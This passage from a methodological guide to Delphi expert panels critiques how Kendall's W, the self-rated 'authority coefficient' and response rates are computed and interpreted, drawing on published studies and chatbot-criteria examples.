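W can also fall below its chance level of 1/m, which suggests that the experts oppose one another. If five of ten experts rank the items in one order and the other five in the reverse order, every item gets the same rank sum and W is 0, even though the experts within each half agree perfectly. Organisers who see a W below 1/m should look for two camps before concluding that the panel has no view.

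### What the p-value tests

The usual test converts W into a chi-square statistic:

chi-square = m(k − 1)W

In the example, the test statistic is 5 × 3 × 0.68 = 10.2. Comparing it with the chi-square distribution with k − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.017. If the five experts had ranked the qualities at random and independently, a W at least this high would occur about 17 times in 1,000.

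A small p-value therefore lets us reject pure chance, but it doesn't show that agreement is strong. With 15 experts ranking 37 items, there are 36 degrees of freedom, and a chi-square of 51.0 is enough for p = 0.05. W then needs to be only 51.0 ÷ (15 × 36) = 0.094, which makes the average correlation between pairs of experts' rankings (15 × 0.094 − 1) ÷ 14, or about 0.03. Knowing one expert's ranking would give us almost no help in predicting another's, yet the organisers could still report "significant agreement (p < 0.05)".

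Larger panels make the test even easier to pass. With 100 experts and the same 37 items, a W of 0.014 is significant, although the average correlation is only 0.004.

The null hypothesis for Kendall's W is that the judges' rankings are independent, and the alternative is that at least one judge agrees with one or more of the others (Legendre 2005, *Species Associations*). A few like-minded experts can therefore make the result significant even if the other panelists' rankings are unrelated.

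In later rounds of a Delphi, panelists have seen feedback on earlier answers, so their own answers are unlikely to be independent. A significant W in round two therefore shows at most that people who had seen the same averages gave somewhat similar answers, and the first-round W is better evidence of a shared view.

### When to use a permutation test

The chi-square distribution is a poor approximation when there are few experts. Legendre compared the chi-square test with a permutation test in simulations and found that, with few experts, the chi-square test was too conservative, so it missed real agreement too often. The permutation test had the correct error rate and was better at detecting agreement.

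A permutation test calculates the p-value from the panel's own rankings. The analyst randomly shuffles each expert's ranks, independently of the other experts, and recalculates W, repeating this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of all W values, including the original, that are at least as high as the original.

Legendre's worked example treats four species of mite as judges that rank ten sites in a bog by how abundant each species is there. W is 0.44, and the chi-square is 15.9 with 9 degrees of freedom. This gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. A permutation test with 9,999 random shuffles gives a p-value of 0.045. For the five experts ranking chatbot qualities, an exact count of the possible rankings gives a p-value below 0.01 instead of 0.017.

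Legendre cites a textbook recommendation to use exact tables instead of the chi-square test when there are at most 7 objects and at most 20 judges. Many Delphi panels are in that range when they rate the top level of an index system, which often has only three to five items. The chi-square test is conservative, so a clearly significant result will normally remain significant under an exact or permutation test. A permutation test is most useful when the result is borderline or when organisers want to claim that a small panel did not agree.

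The analyst can also shuffle only one judge's ranks to test whether that judge agrees with the others. In the mite example, one species had an average correlation of −0.17 with the other three and a p-value of 0.71. The other three agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.67, so removing that species would raise W from 0.44 to about 0.78.

In a Delphi, organisers could use the same test to find experts whose rankings differ from everyone else's. They would then have a reason to read those experts' comments, but it would be wrong to remove the experts to raise W. *Kendall coefficient of concordance* documents these tests in vegan, an add-on package for the free statistical program R.

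### Ties, and ratings bunched at 4 and 5

In most Delphi panels, experts rate each item from 1 to 5 instead of ranking the items, and the software converts each person's ratings into ranks. An expert who rates 37 items on this scale must give many of them the same rating. Tied items each get the average of the places they occupy, so ratings of 5, 5, 4 and 4 become ranks of 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5.

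If all five experts give exactly those ratings, they agree completely. The rank sums are 7.5, 7.5, 17.5 and 17.5, so S is 100. But the ordinary formula gives a W of only 100 ÷ 125 = 0.80, because its maximum assumes that nobody has any ties. The corrected formula lowers the maximum:

W = 12S ÷ (m²(k³ − k) − mT)

T is the sum of t³ − t over every group of tied items in every expert's list, where t is the number of items in the group. Here each expert has two groups of two, and each group contributes 2³ − 2 = 6, so each expert adds 12 to T and the panel's total is 60. The denominator falls from 1,500 to 1,200, and W becomes 1, as it should.

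*The treatment of ties in ranking problems* (Kendall, 1945) had already dealt with ties, as its title suggests. The correction for ties matters more on long lists. If every expert gives 25 items a 5 and 12 items a 4, the uncorrected formula gives only 66% of the proper value, so a W of 0.25 would appear as 0.16.

*Strategic equity compensation* (Park, Sernova and Park, 2026), a Korean Delphi study on paying managers in shares, gives the formula without the correction for ties. Its panel rated items on a seven-point scale, which makes ties unavoidable with more than seven items. The software may have applied the correction anyway, and researchers should report whether it did.

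No correction can help when the ratings barely distinguish the criteria. Suppose ten experts rate ten criteria for a medical chatbot. Each expert gives one criterion a 4 and the rest a 5, and no two experts give the 4 to the same criterion. Every criterion then has a mean of 4.9, a CV of 0.06 and 100% agreement at 4 or 5. The rank sums are also equal, so S and W are both 0. If all ten experts had given every criterion a 5, the corrected formula would divide zero by zero and W would be undefined.

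W can also be high when experts disagree about the ratings themselves. If one expert rates three items 5, 4 and 3 and another rates them 3, 2 and 1, W is 1 because they rank the items in the same order. But their ratings differ by two points on every item, and only the first expert would include any of the three in the test.

W and item-level consensus therefore measure different things. W is relevant only when the organiser wants to rank the criteria by priority or weight them differently. Schmidt (1997) proposed a method based on rank statistics for ranking Delphis, which information systems researchers had used to identify the key issues in their field. Schmidt complained that these researchers' conclusions lacked statistical support.

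### Why W changes when the items change

Organisers often drop, merge or add items between rounds and then compare the W values. But W depends on which items are ranked, so it can change even when no panellist has changed their mind.

Dropping items can change W even when the experts' opinions stay the same. In the example of the five experts, if the organisers drop tone and speed as the lowest priorities, three experts rank accuracy first of the remaining two items and two rank privacy first. The rank sums are 7 and 8, and W falls from 0.68 to 0.04. If the organisers drop privacy and tone instead, W rises to 1.00 because all five experts rank accuracy ahead of speed.

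Dropping the items with the lowest ratings tends to reduce W, because panellists agree most on the contrast between strong and weak items, whereas dropping the items that divide the panel tends to increase it. Organisers who do both can't predict whether W will rise or fall.

To compare W between rounds, organisers can recalculate the first-round W using only items that appeared in both rounds with the same wording and experts who answered both times. Any remaining difference comes from changed ratings.

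### Published values side by side

The table compares five Chinese Delphi studies that used W to describe agreement on criteria for medical training, teaching and health services. The average correlations come from the conversion formula above. Each cell gives the values for the first and second rounds.

| Study | Experts answering | Items | W | Average correlation | How the organisers describe it |
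|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sang and colleagues | 27, 27 | 27, 41 | 0.157, 0.112 | 0.12, 0.08 | "Statistically significant" agreement |
| Li and colleagues | 15, 15 | 59, 58 | 0.161, 0.169 | 0.10, 0.11 | "Satisfactory", improved |
| Du and colleagues | 17, 17 | 64, 61 | 0.217, 0.246 | 0.17, 0.20 | "Moderate" |
| Zeng and colleagues | 17, 17 | 85, 107 | 0.392, 0.405 | 0.35, 0.37 | "Good" |
| Yu and colleagues | 19, 19 | 36, 34 | 0.085, 0.566 | 0.03, 0.54 | Insufficient, then "strong" |

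In *Developing a competency framework for operating room nurse specialist training instructors*, Sang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that W fell between rounds and treat both values as agreement because both are significant. But the values aren't comparable, since the questionnaire grew from 27 items to 41. The average correlation between two experts' rankings in the second round was also only 0.08, so two experts typically ordered the items almost independently, even though they had seen the mean, standard deviation and CV of every item from the first round.

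Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Development of health emergency response capability evaluation framework for primary health institutions*, conclude from a rise of 0.008 in W that coordination improved. The organisers had revised and added indicators between the rounds, so even the direction of the change in agreement is uncertain. W for the panel's ratings of each indicator's feasibility went from 0.197 to 0.199. The item counts in the table are the ones that match the paper's chi-square values.

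*Developing an information literacy competency evaluation framework for Chinese higher vocational students* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "moderate" to describe an average correlation of 0.20 between experts. It also reports W for each level of its index system. For the four top-level items, W was 0.353 in both rounds, so feedback apparently did not change how much the experts agreed on the main priorities.

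The largest change is in Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Development of core competency indicators for emergency medicine residents*, where W for the most detailed indicators rose from 0.085 to 0.566 in one round. With 19 experts and 36 items, 0.085 is statistically significant, yet Yu and colleagues took the first-round values as a sign of insufficient consensus. Sang and colleagues counted a similar value as agreement.

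Yu and colleagues deleted two of these indicators between the rounds, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the middle level of the index had 14 items in both rounds and its W rose from 0.078 to 0.613. The experts must have changed their ratings a great deal, from ordering the items almost independently in round one to giving broadly the same order in round two, after an anonymised summary of everyone's ratings and some rewording. As with any convergence after feedback, the figures don't show whether the experts were persuaded or conformed.

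The abstract makes the final agreement look more uniform than it was. It gives a range of 0.566 to 0.634, but the results table includes a second-round value of 0.319 for the top level and does not include 0.634.

Readers can check a published W by dividing the chi-square by m(k − 1). This works for most of the values from Yu and colleagues, but the chi-square for their 36 detailed indicators in round one is given as 3.111, probably a misprint, since 19 experts and a W of 0.085 should give about 56.5. The figures from Sang and colleagues are harder to explain. Their chi-squares of 138.729 and 133.849 don't match their reported W values and item counts, whether m is the 31 experts they recruited or the 27 who answered. The W values may still be right, but readers can't confirm them.

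### Verbal scales for W

Some researchers describe W with fixed labels. Park and colleagues use one scale, which they call a practical guideline rather than an absolute norm. The blog Healthcare Economist gives another as a common rule of thumb.

| W | Scale in Park and colleagues | Scale in Healthcare Economist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Very low | Slight |
| 0.15 | Low | Slight |
| 0.25 | Low | Fair |
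| 0.35 | Moderate | Fair |
| 0.45 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.55 | Strong | Moderate |

Depending on the scale, Du and colleagues' W of 0.246 is "low" or "fair", and Yu and colleagues' 0.566 is "strong" or "moderate". The blog's scale has a category for "poor" agreement at 0 or below, although W can't be negative. Its bands match those of a well-known scale for kappa, which can be negative, so they probably come from there.

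Both scales also ignore the number of experts, which is a more serious fault. Three experts ranking at random will average a W of 0.33, which counts as "moderate agreement" on Park and colleagues' scale. The average correlation between experts doesn't have this problem, because its chance level is zero for any panel size. Organisers should report it next to W, and then they hardly need a label.

Citing a typical range can also make a low W look normal or abnormal. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Construction of a quality evaluation index system for nutrition nursing clinics*, write that W typically lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and describe a significant W as a sign of good coordination. Their own W was 0.405 for the detailed indicators in round two, which meets both standards. Three of the other four studies in the table have significant results but a second-round W below 0.3. They would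 count as well coordinated by the significance test, even though their W is unusually low by the typical range.

### Is a low W normal with many similar items?

Organisers can defend a low W by arguing that experts can't put 40 important criteria in a consistent order, so the low value doesn't reflect badly on the panel. This argument makes one claim about the length of the list and another about how similar the items are, and the published figures support one better than the other.

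A longer list doesn't by itself reduce W. Neither the chance level, 1/m, nor the conversion to the average correlation depends on the number of items. Zeng and colleagues' panel had a W of 0.405 with 107 items. Du and colleagues' panel agreed less on the 14 middle-level items (0.134) than on the 46 detailed ones (0.237) in the first round, and the same was true in the second (0.203 for 13 items and 0.254 for 44). Yu and colleagues' first-round values for 14 and 36 items were nearly equal. A long questionnaire may still tire experts and make their answers more random, but a low W for 14 items needs another explanation.

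W is high when the differences between items are large compared with the differences between experts. In Du and colleagues' second round, all the means were between 4.47 and 5.00 and no CV exceeded 0.115. The experts considered nearly everything very important, so there was little order for them to agree on. In Yu and colleagues' second round, the means of the 14 middle-level items ranged from 3.68 to 5.00, so the items had a clear order. W was high even though the largest CV among those items had risen from 0.151 to 0.196.

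So the defence works for Du and colleagues. It is much less convincing for Li and colleagues, whose second-round means for importance ranged from 3.20 to 5.00 and whose CVs reached 0.53, more than twice the usual limit. Newly added indicators account for some of this spread, but the items clearly differed in their average ratings, and the experts still ranked them very differently from one another. The same check works for any study with a low W. If the means are all close to the top of the scale and the SDs are small, the items were probably too alike to rank. Wide SDs suggest that the experts disagreed.

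If the items are so similar that experts can't order them consistently, the panel's ratings are poor evidence that one item deserves more weight than another. Yet organisers often calculate weights from those ratings. Sang and colleagues used the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from comparisons between pairs of items. Instead of asking the experts for these comparisons, they derived them from the differences between mean ratings. Equal means counted as 1, or equally important, and any difference up to 0.25 points counted as 2.

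Under this rule, small differences in mean rating can produce large differences in weight. Among the personality traits, self-confidence had a mean of 4.55 and received 35% of the category's weight, while emotion control had a mean of 4.48 and received 23%. The 0.07-point difference in means amounts to about two rating points across the whole panel, so one expert changing a self-confidence rating from 5 to 3 could have eliminated it. With a second-round W of 0.112, we have little reason to expect another panel to put the two traits in the same order.

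An organiser who needs only a list of criteria does not need W, and can use equal weights if the ratings are this close. If priorities matter, it is better to ask the experts for them directly, for example by having each one rank the criteria or choose the five most important. Rankings have no ties unless the organisers allow them, and a low W calculated from them would mean that the experts have no common order of priorities. The organisers should know this before they publish such an order.

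## Self-rated expertise and the authority coefficient

Kendall's W gives every expert's ranking the same weight, whether or not the expert knows the subject. Many of the Chinese studies that report W therefore also report an *authority coefficient* (Cr), which the organisers calculate from the experts' descriptions of their own expertise. When the panel's average Cr reaches 0.7, the organisers usually call the panel authoritative and its results reliable. But panels reach 0.7 easily, and the studies that rely on this threshold offer no evidence that it separates good judgement from bad.

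### Scoring one expert

Each expert rates their familiarity with the subject, which gives the familiarity coefficient (Cs), usually 0.9 for "very familiar", 0.7 for "familiar", 0.5 for "generally familiar", 0.3 for "not very familiar" and 0.1 for "very unfamiliar". They also mark whether each of four bases for judgement had a large, medium or small influence on how they rated the items, and the organisers add up the points to get the judgement coefficient (Ca).

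| Basis for judgement | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Theoretical analysis | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Knowledge of others' work in the field | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Intuition | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The authority coefficient is the average of the two:

Cr = (Ca + Cs) ÷ 2

Suppose a pharmacist on a chatbot panel calls herself "familiar" with the subject and says that experience had a large influence on her ratings and theory a medium one. Her Ca is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9, her Cs is 0.7 and her Cr is 0.80. The panel's Cr is the average of its members' Cr values.

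An expert's answers in the bottom two rows of the table don't change the score, because every option there earns 0.1. *Development of a three-dimensional evaluation system for outpatient healthcare quality*, a study of dental hospitals, used this table. Six of its experts said intuition had a large influence and 12 said it had a small one, and all 18 received 0.1.

That study reports a Ca of 0.943, a Cs of 0.704 and a Cr of 0.824. Recalculating from its counts of answers gives a slightly different Ca (0.975) and Cs (0.686), and the counts total 28 experts for one question and 29 for the other. The recalculated Cr is 0.83, so the error doesn't matter here, but readers can only find such errors when organisers publish the counts.

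### What the 0.7 pass mark demands

An expert who marks every basis as "small" still has a Ca of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, so Cr runs from 0.35 to 0.95, not 0 to 1. The table shows every possible score, with passing scores in bold.

| Familiarity | Ca 0.6 | Ca 0.7 | Ca 0.8 | Ca 0.9 | Ca 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very familiar (0.9) | **0.75** | **0.80** | **0.85** | **0.90** | **0.95** |
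| Familiar (0.7) | 0.65 | **0.70** | **0.75** | **0.80** | **0.85** |
| Generally familiar (0.5) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | **0.70** | **0.75** |
| Not very familiar (0.3) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Very unfamiliar (0.1) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Anyone who claims to be very familiar with the subject passes, whatever they say they based their judgments on. Someone who is only generally familiar with it passes with 0.75 if experience and theory strongly influenced their judgments. A "very familiar" expert on whom neither had much influence gets the same score, although the two described themselves in almost opposite ways.

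Organisers normally apply the pass mark to the panel's average, which makes the mark even easier to reach. If 16 members score 0.85 and four score 0.35, the lowest possible score, the average is 0.75. A high Ca can also make up for a low Cs. Du and colleagues, whose panel chose criteria for students' information literacy, report a Ca of 0.918. At that Ca, the panel would have reached 0.7 even with an average familiarity of 0.48, just below "generally familiar". Its actual Cs was 0.765 and its Cr was 0.841, which they took to indicate high authority and reliable feedback.

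Other published values are similar. Panels on health chatbots and herbal cancer medicines both had a Cr of 0.84. In *Construction of individualised care programmes for patients with pancreatic cancer*, the average was 0.918 and no expert scored below 0.80. Panels that fell below the threshold may never have been published, but a test that nearly every published panel passes can't help a reader choose between them.

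### The same answers under four scoring tables

Researchers use the name Cr for several different calculations. *Developing and validating a digital literacy assessment framework*, a study about trainee physical education teachers, gives the answers of all 20 experts, so readers can rescore them with the tables from other studies. Six experts were very familiar with the subject, eight familiar, four moderately familiar and two not very familiar. Experience had a large influence on 12 of them, a medium one on six and a small one on two.

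| Scoring table | Cs | Ca | Cr |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, with familiarity from 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.825 |
| The usual table, with familiarity from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.775 |
| The pancreatic cancer study's table | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.785 |
| Zhang and colleagues' table | 0.725 | 0.595 | 0.66 |

The same 20 people pass under three tables and fail under the fourth. Zhang and colleagues' table for their stroke criteria gives no points for a small influence and half points for a medium one, so Ca can fall to 0. This makes the test stricter, but they use the same pass mark of 0.7. Their panel scored 0.84 and 0.86 in its two rounds. They describe the scoring as reliable and valid because earlier studies had used it.

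Yu and colleagues did the opposite in their study of emergency medicine, though they call their method standard. They scored practical experience 0.8, theoretical analysis 0.6, Chinese literature 0.5 and international literature 0.4, and added up the scores for the bases each expert selected. An expert who selects experience and theory has a Ca of 1.4. Unless Yu and colleagues rescaled the total, which they don't mention, this expert has an authority coefficient of 0.7 even with a familiarity of zero.

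A Cr therefore means little without its scoring table, and comparing the Cr of two studies is pointless if their tables differ.

### Where the formula and the threshold come from

Researchers in Spain and Latin America use an almost identical formula, which they call the coefficient k, to select experts. In *Origen y desarrollo de un índice de competencia experta*, Cruz Ramírez and Martínez Cepena (2018) traced 21 chains of citations back to look for its source. Only one ended in a citable document, a 1972 article by the Ukrainian researchers Dobrov and Smirnov. That article vaguely attributes the method to Ukrainian specialists, who had developed it in the 1960s to forecast science and technology for Soviet planners.

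k is the average of a self-rating of knowledge, from 0 to 10 divided by 10, and a score for six "sources of argument". The sources include theoretical analysis, experience and intuition, and the last four earn the same points however much influence they had. This is the peculiarity of the bottom two rows in the Chinese table. The formulas are so alike that they probably share an ancestor, but Cruz Ramírez and Martínez Cepena don't discuss the Chinese version, so the link is an inference from the arithmetic.

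Dobrov and Smirnov did not explain why they chose these sources and weights, and they acknowledged that there were other ways to combine the two halves. They used their method to identify "scientific schools", groups of experts who gave similar answers, rather than to bring the panel to a consensus as a Delphi does.

The thresholds are even less well justified. Researchers who use k commonly treat values below 0.5 as low competence and values from 0.8 as high. Cruz Ramírez and Martínez Cepena could not establish where these limits came from and found no scientific argument for them. The earliest use they found was in a 1978 Soviet book. Some researchers exclude only people with a low k, while others accept only those with a high one. An expert who scores 0.75 would therefore be "medium" in a Spanish study and might be excluded, while many Chinese organisers would count the same figure as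 authoritative.

Tracing the claim through the Chinese literature also leads only to citations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2011) state in *Comparison of mail and meeting forms in evaluation of Delphi study* that predictions generally become more accurate as the experts' authority rises, citing a 2009 textbook on rural health surveys by Chen Kun, apparently the same Chen Kun who co-wrote the article. They don't mention a 0.7 threshold. They also calculated Ca differently, as a weighted average of four ratings from 0 to 5, so it could fall to 0.

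More recent studies repeat both claims. *Development of an index system for the scientific literacy of medical staff* links higher authority to greater predictive accuracy but presents no data of its own, and it cites another work for the 0.7 threshold. *Construction of a home-based rehabilitation nursing program* cites one reference for two thresholds, 0.7 for acceptable reliability and 0.8 for high. In *Advancing the service-oriented transition of smart cities*, Wang and Wang (2026) used a Delphi to choose criteria for automated government permits. They write that experts are "generally considered authoritative" above 0.7 but give no source. A Chinese textbook may contain an earlier justification, but none of these studies describes one.

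### Does self-rated expertise predict accuracy?

Researchers can test whether self-rated expertise predicts accuracy only with questions that have known answers. In the RAND experiments, students answered such questions and rated how much they knew about each one. Dalkey concluded that a group's combined rating on a question gave a meaningful estimate of how accurate its answer was.

Dalkey, Brown and Cochran then tested whether organisers could use self-ratings to pick a more accurate subgroup, in *The Delphi Method, III* (1969). They found that this could work, provided the subgroup rated itself substantially higher than the others and was not too small. In a typical Delphi on evaluation criteria, nearly everyone has passed the entry criteria and claims to be familiar with the subject, so neither condition is likely to hold.

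In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues asked working experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, then compared the predictions with the results. The experts largely agreed about who among them was best, but their rankings were a poor guide to who answered accurately, as were qualifications and experience.

These findings are compatible because Dalkey's result is about which questions a group knows more about, while Burgman and colleagues compared people, whose self-ratings also reflect confidence, modesty and status. Two experts who both say "familiar" may have different standards for the word. But when one of them says "familiar" about privacy and "not very familiar" about statistics, they are applying the same standard to both, so the difference is more informative.

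Researchers who use k have mostly tested whether people with high and low scores give different opinions. Cruz Ramírez and Martínez Cepena cite a Spanish study in which people with a k of at least 0.8 gave significantly different opinions from the rest, and a Colombian one in which less expert people stressed aspects that the experts did not consider priorities. Neither study shows which group was right.

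Another reason for caution is that Cr may partly measure how well the organisers explained the task. Wang and colleagues ran the same consultation on health data by post and at a two-day meeting, with 28 experts answering each. The groups had similar lengths of service and nearly everyone held a senior title, but the average Cr was 0.77 by post and 0.83 at the meeting. The organisers had explained the project in detail at the meeting, and Wang and colleagues also suspect that some busy experts who received the form by post had somebody else complete it. They did not assign people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

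Cr hardly changed between rounds in either group. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the self-ratings are repeatable, which it is, but people who overrate their expertise can do so just as consistently.

### Why organisers should still ask

Self-rating takes little effort, and experts know things about themselves that their job titles don't show. A professor of medicine, for example, may never have worked with a language model, and a direct question could reveal that.

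The authority coefficient (Cr) can also show where a panel is weak, if the organisers ask about each topic separately. The study of medical staff's scientific literacy asked 20 senior clinicians this way. Cr was highest for the ability to use literature, at 0.87, and lowest for data processing, at 0.77. The organisers had excluded full-time researchers from the panel, so the clinicians were plausibly least sure of themselves on data processing. Every topic passed the 0.7 mark, and the organisers drew no conclusion from the gap. They could have recruited two or three statisticians for the data-processing part of the questionnaire.

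A single authority coefficient (Cr) for the whole panel hides gaps in its expertise. In *Developing a value assessment index system of anti-tumour commercial Chinese polyherbal preparation*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 32 experts how to judge the value of traditional Chinese medicines for cancer. They read a Cr of 0.84 as proof of "superior authority", but acknowledge that the panel had few specialists in Chinese medicine. They suggest that this may be why the characteristics of Chinese medicine received only 6.6% of the total weight, while safety and efficacy together received over 60%.

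Cr is especially likely to mislead on an AI panel because the panel usually mixes professions. Wang and Wang sensibly recruited experts in law, management and technology for their work on automated permits. But a lawyer on such a panel can truthfully claim long experience and a strong theoretical background and still be unable to judge a criterion about the software. The lawyer's high Cr then counts as authority on both legal and software criteria.

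People also have reasons to overrate themselves. Being invited to join an expert panel is flattering, and few people reply that they are very unfamiliar with the subject. In studies that use k to choose the panel, a low rating means exclusion. Cruz Ramírez and Martínez Cepena pooled 20 such studies with 454 candidates and found that 70% rated high, 25% medium and only 3% low, so the calculation removed almost nobody. They attribute this imbalance, however, to the organisers' choice of candidates, who are never a random sample.

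In *Reformulación del coeficiente k para juicio de personas expertas* (2026), González Campos, Aspee and colleagues propose adding objective and contextual criteria to the self-assessment. This would make the score harder to inflate, but somebody would still have to choose the weights and the pass mark.

### Four other ways to use expertise

In the 272-expert risk study, panelists rated only the risks they felt they knew about. Dalkey's experiments support this use of self-rating, in which people compare their own knowledge across topics and not with other people's. However, different people then rate different items, so a gap between two items may come from who rated them. People may also choose the topics that worry them most. Organisers who offer a "not my field" option should leave those answers out of the percentage, publish the number of raters for each item, and set a minimum number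 of raters in advance.

Organisers can verify a candidate's background themselves. Zhang and colleagues required at least ten years in the field and an associate senior title. Du and colleagues set quotas for four disciplines and had team members screen the candidates independently. Their criteria asked for an associate senior title or an equivalent qualification, and eight of the 17 experts held a mid-level title. The team presumably accepted those eight as having equivalent qualifications, but readers can't tell how it decided.

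Entry criteria keep out people with no relevant background, and quotas ensure that each profession is represented. Burgman and colleagues' results suggest that both are weaker at ranking the people who get in. Entry criteria can also make Cr redundant. For example, Xia and colleagues admitted only experts who were familiar with the topic, so a high familiarity score was almost guaranteed.

**Reporting results by subgroup.** Suppose 15 panelists rate the criterion "The chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right". Six say they are familiar or very familiar with testing confidence, and all six rate it 4 or 5. Four of the other nine do the same. Overall agreement is 10 out of 15, or 67%, so the criterion fails a 75% threshold. If the organisers publish the subgroup results alongside the overall figure, readers can see that support was unanimous among those who said they knew the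 topic. Readers may conclude that the other nine didn't understand the criterion, or that specialists overvalue their own speciality. The panelists' comments might show which explanation is right, and the organisers could explain the criterion better before the next round.

**Weighting by performance.** Most tools for predicting an expert's accuracy use records of that expert's past performance (Forrester, 2005, *The Quality of Expert Judgment*). Roger Cooke's Classical Model creates such a record during the study. The organisers write questions about the field that they can answer but the experts can't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer nine times out of ten. The organisers then calculate two measures, statistical accuracy and information (Cooke, 2016, *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*).

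Statistical accuracy is the probability that an expert whose ranges were sound would do at least as badly by chance. If an expert answers ten questions, and two true answers fall below the ranges, two fall above and the rest split evenly around the middle estimates, statistical accuracy is about 0.10. For a second expert with three below and three above, it is about 0.002. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, because anyone can be right by giving enormous ones. The organisers multiply the two measures to get each expert's weight, and give no weight to anyone whose accuracy is below a minimum. If both experts meet the minimum and their ranges are equally narrow, the first gets more than 50 times the weight of the second.

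Weights based on test questions don't depend on panellists' titles or self-confidence. However, they can be determined by two or three questions, and the organisers have to show that the test questions resemble the ones they want answered.

### When a criterion has no known answer

Cooke's weights can't identify who is best at judging how much "admits uncertainty" should count in a chatbot's score, because that is a value judgement. For example, asking experts how many of 200 recorded answers were wrong would only show who estimates error rates well.

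Hnatiienko and Snytyuk, in *A posteriori determination of expert competence under uncertainty*, propose estimating experts' relative competence afterwards from the group's ranking. This needs no known answers, but the result depends on the judgement the organisers want to check. If closeness to the group's ranking raises an expert's estimated competence, a lone dissenter with a good objection will look incompetent. In a Delphi, where experts have already seen the group's answers, the method could also reward conformity.

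| Option | Possible without a known answer? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping items | Yes | Different people rate each item |
| Entry criteria | Yes | Seniority is a poor guide to accuracy |
| Results by subgroup | Yes | Small groups, and specialists may favour their own field |
| Competence from the group's ranking | Yes | Can penalise dissent |
| Performance weighting | Only for related factual questions | Says nothing about values |

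Many disputes about an AI criterion are partly factual. For example, experts may disagree about a test for overconfident answers because some think such answers are rare. An organiser who has measured how often they occur should put the figure in the questionnaire, which is better than giving more weight to the experts who guessed it. Performance weighting is more useful when the fact is still unknown, as when the panel must forecast how often the next generation of chatbots will give overconfident answers. The organisers can weight those forecasts and leave the importance ratings unweighted.

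For the importance ratings, organisers can check that experts meet the entry criteria for their profession, ask about familiarity next to every item or group of items, and let people opt out. They can then publish the number of experts at each level of familiarity and each group's ratings. This takes no more of the experts' time than the questions behind Ca and Cs, and the organisers don't have to defend a pass mark.

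## Response rates and dropout

Some experts leave a panel before the last vote, so the final percentages describe only those who stayed. Many Chinese studies report the share of questionnaires returned in each round as the *positive coefficient* and treat a high value as evidence of a sound study. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count anything above 70% as good. But a panel can pass that mark in every round and still lose the experts whose objections mattered most.

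### Four quantities called "response rate"

| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Uptake | People who answered round one ÷ people invited |
| Response within a round | People who answered the round ÷ people who received its questionnaire |
| Retention | People who answered both the first and the last round ÷ people who answered the first |
| Missing answers on an item | People who answered the round without rating the item ÷ people who answered the round |

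Attrition is 100% minus retention. The 79% of the 272-expert risk panel who finished all three rounds, for instance, is a retention figure.

*Working towards consensus on methods used to elicit participant-reported safety data*, a Delphi on malaria drug trials, shows how much uptake, response per round and retention can differ. The organisers invited 72 researchers, and 25 answered round one (35% uptake). In round two, 16 of the 25 responded (64%), one of them only in part. The organisers invited the 15 who had completed round two to round three, and ten responded (67%). About two thirds responded in each later round, but only 40% of those who answered round one also answered round three, and they were 14% of the people first invited.

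The share of invited people who take part in a Delphi is often impossible to work out. For *Strengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies*, a checklist for studies of how genes affect drug responses, the organisers asked research networks and journal editors to forward the survey, so nobody knows how many people received it. Published first-round response rates also use different denominators. *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates* (Gargon, Crew and colleagues, 2019) examined 31 Delphis that chose outcomes for medical trials. It left first-round rates out of its analysis because some studies calculated them from the number of people invited and others from the number who had agreed to take part.

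A round's completion rate can depend heavily on whether it is calculated from everyone invited or only from those who replied. One of the three surveys that Manyara and colleagues reanalysed invited about 1,500 people, of whom 584 replied and 384 completed round one. The reported 66% is a share of those who replied, and the equivalent share of those invited is about 26%.

Missing answers on single items can also shrink a panel. Manyara and colleagues excluded everyone who had skipped an item or answered "unsure", which cut the burn-care survey from 794 people to 553. The organisers of the pharmacogenetics checklist instead excluded each person only from the items that person could not score. In round two, more than 10% of the panel gave no score on three of the 99 items. This method keeps more of the data, but the denominator can then differ from item to item, as in the votes on stroke robots.

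### How a loss becomes a 100% response

Suppose a team invites 20 experts to rate criteria for a chatbot. Twelve answer round one, nine of those answer round two, and the same nine answer round three. If the team calculates each later response rate from only the people who answered the previous round, the rates for the three rounds are 60%, 75% and 100%. The rate rises each round even though fewer than half of the 20 experts remain at the end.

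Response rates tend to rise from round to round when only those who answered the previous round are invited, because each round removes the people least inclined to answer. Boel, Navarro-Compán and colleagues (2021), in *Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey*, ran a three-round Delphi on what trials should measure in axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. In the half of the study that used this rule, response rose from 65% to 78% and then 91%, but only 86 of the 187 people originally invited answered the third round.

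The table compares that half of the study with the malaria Delphi, Zhang and colleagues' stroke index, and *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth*, which had two rounds.

| Delphi | Uptake | Response in the last round | Retention | Last-round answers as a share of people invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 25 of 72 (35%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 14% |
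| Youth treatment | 74 of 150 (49%) | 38 of 74 (51%) | 38 of 74 (51%) | 25% |
| Spinal arthritis | 122 of 187 (65%) | 86 of 95 (91%) | 86 of 122 (70%) | 46% |
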